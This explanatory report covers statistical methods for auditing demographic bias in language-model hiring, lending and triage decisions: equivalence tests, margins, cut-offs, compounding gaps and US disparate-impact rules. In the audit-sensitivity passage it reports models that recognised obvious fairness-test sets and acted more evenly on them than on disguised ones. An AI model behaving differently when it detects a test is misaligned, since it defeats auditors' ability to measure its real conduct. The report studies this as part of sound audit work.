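To show that a gap is too small to matter, an auditor has to rule out every gap large enough to matter. A non-significant result doesn't do this. In the pain audit, for example, a 10-point gap in opioid offers was not significant after correction across the study, but its confidence interval reached almost 18 points.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, observes that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. If auditors make this mistake, a company could make its model look fair by collecting very little data, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026). Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, recommend describing a null result from such a small audit as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

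A significant result doesn't show harm either, because a very large audit can detect tiny gaps.

### Comparing the interval with a margin

The auditor first needs a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest gap they would act on. A gap can favour either group, so the margin applies on both sides of zero. The table uses a margin of one percentage point, so gaps between −1 and +1 points are too small to act on.

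| Measured gap (points) | 95% interval | Significant? | Interval compared with the margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | no | entirely inside | too small to matter |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | yes | entirely inside | real, but too small to matter |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 | yes | crosses one end | real, but may or may not matter |
| 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | yes | entirely outside | large enough to matter |
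| 2.0 | −2.4 to 6.4 | no | crosses both ends | inconclusive |

Neither the first nor the last audit found a statistically significant gap, but only the first shows that the gap is small. The data from the last audit, the earlier example with 1,000 answers per group, are compatible with a gap of six points.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) use this comparison to reach one of three verdicts: pass, fail or insufficient information. Insufficient information does not count as a pass, so a firm has to collect enough data to show that its prices are fair.

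### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that the gap is zero. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor has to reject it. The usual method, which drug regulators adopted first, consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the margin Δ and the error rate, usually 5%.
2. Measure the gap and its standard error, allowing for repeated names and documents.
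3. Test the gap against the lower end of the margin. If (gap + Δ) / standard error is above 1.645, reject gaps of −Δ or below.
4. Test it against the upper end. If (gap − Δ) / standard error is below −1.645, reject gaps of +Δ or above.
5. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject, and report the larger p-value.

The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must succeed. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the stricter 95% interval.

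For example, suppose an auditor sends a million queries using 100 names per group and 2,500 résumés. With the same variation between names and résumés as in earlier examples, the standard error is 0.2 points. The model selects 50.5% of one group and 50.0% of the other, and the margin is one point.

| Test | Calculation | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the gap different from zero? | 0.5 / 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.012 |
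| Is it above −1? | (0.5 + 1) / 0.2 | 7.5 | below 0.001 |
| Is it below +1? | (0.5 − 1) / 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.006 |

All three tests reject their null hypotheses, so the model does favour the first group, but by less than one point. The 90% interval, 0.17 to 0.83, also lies above zero and below one point.

A finding of equivalence means that a gap is smaller than a chosen margin, not that it is zero. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, advises against writing that there is "no effect" and recommends always stating the margin. The meaning of the result depends on that margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages. The differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, so they counted as equivalent under a margin of 10 points. That margin matched the tolerance the benchmark used for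 its difficulty levels, but in a hiring audit it would be wide enough to include almost every gap in the previous section.

### The minimum-effect test

The minimum-effect test shows that a gap is large enough to matter. Its null hypothesis is that the gap lies within the margin, and the auditor rejects it if:

(|gap| − Δ) / standard error > 1.645

The earlier audit with 20 names per group and 500 résumés found a gap of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.4. Against a margin of one point, z is (2.0 − 1) / 0.4 = 2.5, so the auditor can conclude that the gap is larger than one point. A measured gap of 1.5 points with the same standard error would not have supported that conclusion.

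This test avoids the problem Meehl described, because a true gap is almost never exactly zero but may well be smaller than one point.

With enough data, one of the two tests will usually be conclusive unless the true gap is very close to the margin. If the gap equals the margin exactly, a conclusive result from either test would be a mistake, however many answers the auditor collects.

### Why very large samples suit these tests

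As a sample grows, an equivalence test becomes better at confirming that a small gap is too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, uses equivalence tests on more than 11,000 paired trials because even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant in an ordinary test.

The table shows how many independent answers an auditor needs for an 80% chance of demonstrating that a gap is below one point, if selection rates are near 50%.

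| True gap (points) | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 124,000 |
| 0.8 | 773,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 million |

These figures assume independence. Ignoring correlation makes the standard error too small, which leads to false accusations in a significance test and false reassurance in an equivalence test. If the audit with 20 names per group had measured a gap of 0.5 points, the naive standard error of 0.1 would have put the upper end of the 90% interval at 0.66 points, inside a one-point margin. The correct standard error of 0.4 puts it at 1.16, outside the margin. With 20 names per group and a one-point spread between names, no number of queries could show that the gap is below half a point.

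### Where the margin comes from

Auditors can best set a margin by considering the consequences of the gap, which a later section discusses. They also use legal ratios, noise floors and earlier findings.

The four-fifths rule allows an impact ratio as low as 0.8, which is a gap of 10 percentage points when the higher selection rate is 50% but only one point when it is 5%. Huang and Hooker applied the same ratio to prices, along with a 5% limit on price differences taken from a draft Colorado regulation. They compared quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers between areas with a non-white majority and other areas, adjusting for risk. At one insurer, Trumbull, their estimate implies that drivers in majority-non-white areas paid about 14% more. The ratio allows prices up to 25% higher, so this difference is acceptable under it, but it far exceeds the 5% limit. Huang and Hooker required insurers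 to meet both limits, and all 34 failed.

An audit that bases its margin on the noise floor can show only that changing the name affects a model's answers no more than rerunning the same prompt does. It also allows a wider margin for a model whose answers are erratic.

For replications, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The textbook chapter calls this a useful first step but also an arbitrary one. This is obvious in large audits, because how much unfairness the second auditor tolerates would depend on how many answers the first could afford to collect. The margin would be 3.4 points if the original audit had 1,000 independent answers per group, but 0.11 points if it had a million.

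Auditors may also be tempted to choose whatever margin their sample can meet, which the European Medicines Agency rejects for drug trials. If a trial of a feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters, the researchers should say so.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always claim equivalence by making the margin wide enough to contain the confidence interval. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) gives the example of a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5, which passes the test if the margin is set at 0.51.

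Campbell and Gustafson also discuss advice from a European regulatory committee that allowed researchers to tighten a margin after seeing the results but not widen it. They point out that researchers could exploit this by declaring the widest possible margin and then shrinking it to fit the results. If researchers shrink it as far as the data allow, an identical second trial would confirm the result only about half the time.

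A margin set in advance can still be unreasonable. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their planned margin, a difference of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later judged that margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a fixed margin and should report the smallest bound their data support. In the worked example, the auditor would report that the gap is below 0.83 points. This would show that the gap is too small to matter for a reader whose threshold is one point, but not for one whose threshold is half a point. The guarantee holds only if the auditor chooses the confidence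 level in advance, rather than trying several and picking the most attractive bound. Koobs and Koning also develop a method that allows the auditor to choose the level afterwards.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by always publishing the bound but declaring a pass only if the bound is smaller than a margin set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls margins derived from the data "exclusion bounds" and treats a result as inconclusive if its bound is larger than any defensible margin.

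### An audit that tested for equivalence

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. The direction of the bias therefore depended partly on the question format.

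*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The team sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three others (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each domain, they used 12 profiles and 40 full names, ten for each of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

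The team planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each domain and format. None was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The main test was for a reversal between ratings and rankings of Black applicants in hiring. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which includes a reversal of the size Lukk found.

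The equivalence tests are more informative. The team took both margins, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, from Lukk's results. The table compares Black applicants with white ones. The bound is whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero. I calculated it for lending and triage from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Gap (95% interval) | Bound | Margin | Gap of the published size excluded? |
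|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.084 | 0.090 | yes |
| Lending, rating | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.070 | 0.090 | yes |
| Triage, rating | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.018 | 0.090 | yes |
| Hiring, ranking, first 150 sets | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.174 | 0.067 | no |
| Hiring, ranking, all 750 sets | 0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.052 | 0.067 | yes |

The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a p-value of 0.029. They would have failed under the European Medicines Agency's rule, because the 95% interval extends past the margin.

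The first 150 sets of rankings were inconclusive, so the team added 600 more, disclosing that they had already seen the first result. Testing twice gives two chances of a false pass, but the second p-value, 0.013, is low enough to pass even with a Bonferroni correction for two tests. A bigger problem is that the test compares Black and white applicants, while its margin came from a penalty against Asian claimants, so it doesn't rule out a penalty of that size for Asian job applicants.

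The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the audit could have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions in either domain.

For an employer, the yes-or-no decisions are probably the most useful result. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The team set no margin for this outcome, but the interval excludes gaps larger than half a point for these profiles. When the models submitted their decisions through a function call, the format that automated systems often use, the gap was 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The paper concludes that function calls "change nothing", but I would call that result inconclusive because the interval includes a four-point gap.

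### Could the audit have detected a gap?

A careless audit is more likely to pass an equivalence test. If a faulty script left the names out of the requests, the measured gap would be close to zero and the model would appear fair. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity, and the European Medicines Agency warns that an equivalence result may be impossible to interpret without it.

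An auditor can check part of this by planting a disparity of known size and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. The team did so in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Measured disparity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the two smallest are not distinguishable from zero, and the disputed penalty of 0.067 lies between them. The team also did not measure whether the models understood what the names were meant to signal.

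The team also ran Lukk's original aid requests on the same five models. Both gaps had the published direction, but both intervals included zero.

Some of the rankings show how an insensitive test can produce a perfect result. When a set contained one application under four names from different groups, the models tied all four every time. An equivalence test on these sets would pass at any margin. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. The models also described 89% of the sets as fairness or bias tests when asked in an open question what the request was for.

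The team therefore relied on disguised sets, which mixed applications of different quality. In their own words, the models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. The figure rose to 70% with a multiple-choice question, but the same question gave 74% for disguised sets with no racial comparison, so it probably suggested the answer. Lukk found a similar contrast when models divided $10,000 between claimants. The typical model split the money equally in every obvious comparison of race but in only 2% of the disguised ones, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

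List position had a clearer effect than race in the disguised sets. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the audit couldn't establish that the difference between the two was real. Random ordering prevents list position from creating a gap between groups, but an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would still give some of them an advantage.

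Twelve résumés can't represent the range of applicants an employer sees, which limits how far these results generalise. A name may matter more for types of applicant that the audit left out. The 40 name pairs seem to be less of a problem, because removing any one of them changed the main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The equivalence bounds also don't account for variation between runs, even though two of the services introduced randomness that the team couldn't control.

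### Does a borrowed margin say anything about harm?

Lukk measured the size of the gaps in charitable aid and described them as small, but didn't measure whether they harmed anyone. Showing that a hiring gap is smaller than one of these therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

The largest rating gap that the hiring test did not rule out was 0.084 points, and the effect of such a gap on interviews depends on which ratings change. The gap could mean that 8.4% of one group receive a rating one point higher than they would have with names from the other group. Suppose the employer interviews only applicants rated 4 or above. If those applicants all move from 1 to 2, nobody gains an interview. If they all move from 3 to 4, the gap in interview rates is 8.4 percentage points.

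The borrowed figures are also uncertain. Lukk's intervals run from 0.05 to 0.14 for the rating gap and from 0.017 to 0.116 for the ranking gap. When drug researchers use past trials to show that a new drug beats a placebo, the European Medicines Agency allows a margin no larger than the lower end of the past interval. Under that rule, the margins would be 0.05 and 0.017, and both hiring tests would fail.

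The objection shows that these margins can't certify a model as fair, but the team explicitly warns against reading the results that way. They wanted to know whether a published finding applies in other domains, and the published effect is a natural standard for that question. Using a public figure also limits the team's freedom to pick a convenient number. An employer would need a margin for the decision itself, such as one percentage point in shortlisting rates. For these 12 profiles, the yes-or-no results would have met that margin, but the results from function calls would not.

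## When can a small average gap do serious harm?

An equivalence test on an average gap shows only that the average is small. The average can be close to zero because opposite gaps in different jobs cancel, or because a few jobs have large gaps and most have none. Even a gap that is equally small in every job can produce very unequal outcomes if employers take only the highest scorers, or if applicants face the same bias at every step.

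### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose a model shortlists 45% of women and 50% of men for engineering jobs, and does the reverse for nursing jobs. If the same number of people apply for each kind of job, and half of the applicants for each are women, the overall gap is zero, although every applicant faces a gap of five percentage points.

Researchers at Bocconi University reported a pattern like this in *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT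 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3.

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations combined, the gap almost disappeared.

The team also simulated a first round of selection. In the male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to reach the shortlist. The seriousness of that gap depends on the shortlisting rate, which the published summaries don't include. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women are shortlisted, the impact ratio is 0.90, but if the rates are 15% and 10.2%, it is 0.68.

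In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says a model can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies disagreed. It probably explains part of the disagreement, but those studies also used different models, prompts and signs of identity.

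No single correction can remove gaps that point in opposite directions. If an employer raised every woman's score by 2.7%, the gap in male-dominated jobs would close and the one in female-dominated jobs would double. The instructions the team tried didn't remove the gaps either. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation.

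Part of the bias came from the résumés, in which the models more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues. Even with names, pronouns and other direct references to gender removed, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed. More detail about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but didn't remove the bias in scoring.

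The gender differences in recommended pay did not cancel out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially unequal pay, the difference reached about $186. When names signalled gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 suggested more.

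A smaller audit found a similar split with Mexican CVs. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupational categories, changing only the name and stated gender. In traditionally masculine roles, female candidates' CVs scored higher when the name and gender were changed to a man's.

Biases do not always cancel out. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. All 22 chose the woman more often overall. Unlike in the Bocconi study, the models compared two people directly, which may lead them to favour one group in a way that scoring each person separately does not.

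Very large audits are most useful for finding gaps in individual occupations, which takes far more data than measuring the average. The Bocconi team had 360 résumés per occupation, about 180 for each gender. If shortlisting rates are near 50% and each résumé counts once, the standard error for one occupation is 5.3 points, larger than the 4.8-point gap. The team could detect that gap only by grouping similar occupations. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it in any given occupation would need about 1,700 independent answers per gender, or 333,000 for all 98 occupations. With a Bonferroni correction for 98 tests, the total rises to nearly 800,000.

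### Large gaps in a few positions

An average can also dilute a large gap. Suppose an employer hires for ten positions, each with the same number of applicants from each of two groups. For nine positions, it selects 50% of each group, and for the tenth, it selects 50% of one group and 25% of the other. The overall selection rates are 50% and 47.5%, an impact ratio of 0.95, but the less favoured group's chances of selection for the tenth position are half the other group's.

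In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this in real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics, which did not use language models, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in the company's own database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions had an average of 2,404 applications, so applicants who were not recommended were unlikely to advance.

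Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate was less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate for that position, and the difference was statistically significant. They analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
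|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule on the overall rates, which agrees with pymetrics's own earlier analysis. But when the 772 positions are examined separately, 136 had adverse impact on Black applicants before correction, and about 82 did afterwards. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 16.7% of the positions had adverse impact after correction.

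The corrected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, much more than 10.6%. This may be partly because gaps are easier to detect in positions with many applicants. If these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications would have succeeded. That is a gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants overall.

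The 29-point figure is probably too high, because Bommasani and colleagues chose these positions for their large measured gaps and compared each group with whichever group had the highest measured rate. Even a much smaller figure would be several times the overall gap.

However, Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups and many positions had too few applicants who did.

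The gaps don't show that pymetrics treated two equally good applicants differently, because the data contain no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job. The study also covers only one vendor. But it shows that audits based on counterfactual pairs can miss such gaps. Pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model during training, and the games had no names to change, so a test that swapped names would have found nothing.

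### Selective cut-offs

In the examples so far, a small average gap hid a large gap for some people. A gap that is small for everyone can also do serious harm when an employer chooses only a few applicants.

Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and one group's average is lower by d standard deviations. The employer selects everyone above a cut-off t, measured in standard deviations above the favoured group's average. Then:

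impact ratio = [1 − Φ(t + d)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the ratio for three values of d.

| Share of favoured group selected | Ratio, d = 0.05 | Ratio, d = 0.1 | Ratio, d = 0.2 | Gap when d = 0.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from its centre. Lowering a group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation removes about 8% of the people who would have been above a cut-off in the middle of the curve, but 24% of the few who would have been above a cut-off far out in the tail.

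As selection gets stricter, the ratio between the groups' selection rates gets worse, but the gap in percentage points shrinks. With d = 0.1 and a 1% selection rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants per group would select 100 people from one group and 76 from the other. An auditor using a margin of one percentage point would classify that difference as too small to matter. The auditor would also need about 24,000 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 2,500 for the same d at a 50% selection rate.

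The same effect can occur with no average gap if one group's scores are less spread out. If the averages are equal, a group whose standard deviation is 5% smaller than the other's has an impact ratio of 0.89 at a selection rate of 10% and 0.72 at 1%. An audit that compares only average scores can't detect this.

These figures depend on how the scores are distributed. Language models often rate applicants in whole numbers, which produces many ties, so an employer may not be able to set the cut-off at exactly 1%. A name may also affect some applicants' scores more than others. If it matters only for borderline applicants, the ratio at a very high cut-off could be close to 1. An auditor should therefore measure the gap at the cut-off the employer will use rather than extrapolate from the average.

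Small changes in a résumé can easily change who is above a cut-off. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open-weight models rewrite real résumés to fit job postings and ranked the results by similarity to the posting. In a pool of 20 candidates, one round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five. The original résumés did not support 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences, but even when these sentences were replaced or removed, more than a third of the original top five lost their places.

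That experiment did not compare groups, and reshuffling alone doesn't favour anyone on average. Reshuffling would create a group gap if one group used rewriting tools more, or if the tools wrote better résumés for that group, as the Bocconi results suggest they may.

### Repeated stages and repeated applications

Hiring usually has several stages, and an applicant has to pass all of them. If a group's impact ratio is 0.97 at each of five stages, its overall ratio is 0.97⁵, or 0.86. After eight stages it would be 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the ratio at each stage is well above it.

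This multiplication assumes that the ratio stays at 0.97 among the people who pass each stage. Whether it does depends on whether the stages measure something new. The next table uses scores with d = 0.1, and each stage passes 40% of the favoured group's remaining applicants.

| Process | Favoured group selected | Other group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 40% | 36.2% | 0.90 |
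| Five stages, all using the same score | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.76 |
| Five stages, each with a new, independent score | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.61 |

When every stage uses the same score, the process is equivalent to a single selective cut-off. When each stage uses a new score, the bias affects the group again, so the ratio falls further. An employer whose model filters the same résumé repeatedly is closer to the first case. An employer that uses different models for the résumé, a written test and an interview transcript is closer to the second, if all the models are biased in the same direction.

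Applying to many employers, by contrast, reduces the relative disadvantage if they decide independently, because an applicant needs only one offer. Suppose 20 employers each make offers to 10% of applicants from one group and 9.7% from another. The ratio for a single application is 0.97. Over all 20 applications, the chance of at least one offer is 87.8% for the first group and 87.0% for the second, a ratio of 0.99.

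Bommasani and colleagues tested this with people who applied to several positions screened by pymetrics. The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applicants. If every decision had been independent with that probability of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would have been rejected from all ten. In fact, 10% and 4% were. The team's own comparison, which allows for the positions' different rejection rates, also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

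One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so people who applied again usually didn't take a new test. The researchers also found 42 models that different employers shared. An applicant who failed with one employer would automatically fail with any other that used the same model.

The team had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants to see whether applying elsewhere would have helped. Of the 939 applicants with results, even the least successful would have been recommended by 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the team also simulated people applying more widely to jobs like those they had already chosen. Each person had to apply for 25 jobs before the share rejected from every job they applied for fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

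Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment described earlier, in which researchers sent invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69 for the difference). Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the extra rejections may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

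The comparison is weaker than it appears. The researchers in that experiment made the applications about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent human recruiters would also tend to agree on which are weakest. A fairer test would send the same real applicants to several vendors.

Repetition can also widen a small pay gap, depending on how employers set salaries. If a model suggests a first salary 1.6% lower for a woman than for a man, and both then get the same percentage raises, she will stay 1.6% behind. If each new employer instead bases its offer on her previous salary and a model takes off another 1.6%, she will be 7.7% behind after five offers, counting the first.

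### Two simulations of small biases

*Male-Female Differences*, by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich (1996), is the best-known demonstration that small biases can accumulate. It uses a computer simulation of a company with eight levels, from 500 employees at the bottom to 10 at the top. Men and women start in equal numbers with the same distribution of performance scores, and the company promotes the highest scorers to fill vacancies. The simulation then adds a small bonus to every man's score.

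When the bonus explained 1% of the variance in scores, women ended up with 35% of the top jobs. When it explained 5%, they had 29%.

A bias that explains 1% of the variance corresponds to a d of about 0.2, Cohen's value for a small effect. In the earlier table, with that d, a single cut-off that selects 1% of the favoured group selects the other group at 0.58 times that rate, which would leave women with about 37% of the places. So the result may come mainly from how few people reach the top, with the repeated promotions adding little.

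Hardy and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in Context*, combined recent experiments in which managers rated candidates who differed in gender and qualifications. The bias against women was d = 0.30, much smaller than the effect of qualifications, which was 1.61. They then used these results to simulate how companies recruit, evaluate and select applicants under many conditions. In the simulations, the bias produced meaningful amounts of discrimination and lost productivity even when the company's assessments were very accurate, and it undermined efforts to recruit more women.

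Both simulations assume that the bias always favours the same group, that nothing counteracts it, and that it is larger than most audits of language models have found. The callback rates from Gao and colleagues can be used to estimate how far a name would have to shift a bell-shaped score to produce each gap. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is close to Martell's smaller bias. For race, the shift is 0.03 or less in 11 of the 14 models. With a shift of 0.03, even an employer who selected only 1% of applicants would have an impact ratio of about 0.92.

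### Do small effects add up?

Psychologists have argued for years about when a small effect can do serious harm, often over the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate social groups with good or bad qualities. Its scores predict discriminatory behaviour only weakly.

Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek (2015) replied that a statistically small effect can still have large consequences for society when it applies to many people or to the same person many times. In *Small Effects*, Götz and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that complex behaviour has many causes, each likely to have a small effect, and that such effects can become important over time or across a population.

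Oswald and colleagues (2015) replied to Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek that the societal significance of these effects was unknown. They argued that an effect that varies between situations might not accumulate, so researchers need to show that it does. Anvari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, likewise argued that researchers who say any small effect matters should give reasons that others can check, including evidence that the effect accumulates and that no other process counteracts it. For example, people may get used to a repeated influence or change their behaviour in response.

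The two conditions from Greenwald and colleagues lead to different kinds of harm. If a one-percentage-point gap in interview rates applies to a million applicants from one group, 10,000 fewer of them get an interview. That total doesn't depend on whether harms accumulate, but each person's chance falls by only one point. The objections of Oswald, Anvari and their colleagues apply mainly to the separate question of whether the same people lose repeatedly.

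Automation makes it easy to repeat a small gap across many decisions. Carrasco Farré considers the Bocconi gaps small, but thinks they could have a very large total effect if models are used on thousands or millions of applications. But a model that replaces a more biased recruiter reduces the total effect, so the relevant comparison is with the decisions employers would otherwise make.

### Evidence from language models

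The most direct evidence for accumulation comes from an early version of the Bocconi project. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) found that the bias against women increased when models both wrote the CVs and screened them. This covers only two consecutive stages of a career, and the overall bias at that time was against women. The 2026 results suggest that the effect depends on the occupation.

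Small biases could also grow if a model learns from its own decisions. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. The ethnic groups were invented, so the models could not have learned stereotypes about them in training. The models still learned from the simulation to sort candidates into types of job by group, and did worse than people. An audit that sends every request separately would miss this, because the model would have no earlier decisions to learn from.

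When models share a bias, it is harder for applicants to escape it by applying elsewhere. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, the newer models with a significant race gap all favoured Black names. But these average gaps don't show whether different models reject the same individuals, which determines how many people are rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues note that even models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model.

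There is also evidence that biases offset one another. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a slight preference for women and non-white candidates, which they suspect comes from the training developers use to correct bias. If a model screens applicants and biased managers then choose among them, this preference could partly compensate for the managers' bias. GPT-4o-mini's preference for women in callbacks could likewise partly offset the effect of its lower salary estimates for them.

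Biases that offset each other can make two groups' totals equal without compensating the people they harmed. A woman rejected by a model for an engineering job gains nothing when it favours a different woman for a nursing job, and a callback doesn't make up for a lower salary. To find out whether biases accumulate or offset for individuals, an auditor would have to send the same simulated applicants through every stage, from writing the résumé to setting the salary, and compare their final outcomes with those of their counterfactual pairs.

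## What size of disparity do laws and courts act on?

American employment law doesn't set a size at which a disparity becomes unlawful. Federal agencies and courts have mostly relied on two rules of thumb, one based on the ratio of selection rates and the other on statistical significance. The two rules often give different results in very large audits. Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing the guidelines that contain the ratio rule.

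### The four-fifths rule and the two-standard-deviation rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then validate the procedure by showing with data that it measures or predicts job performance.

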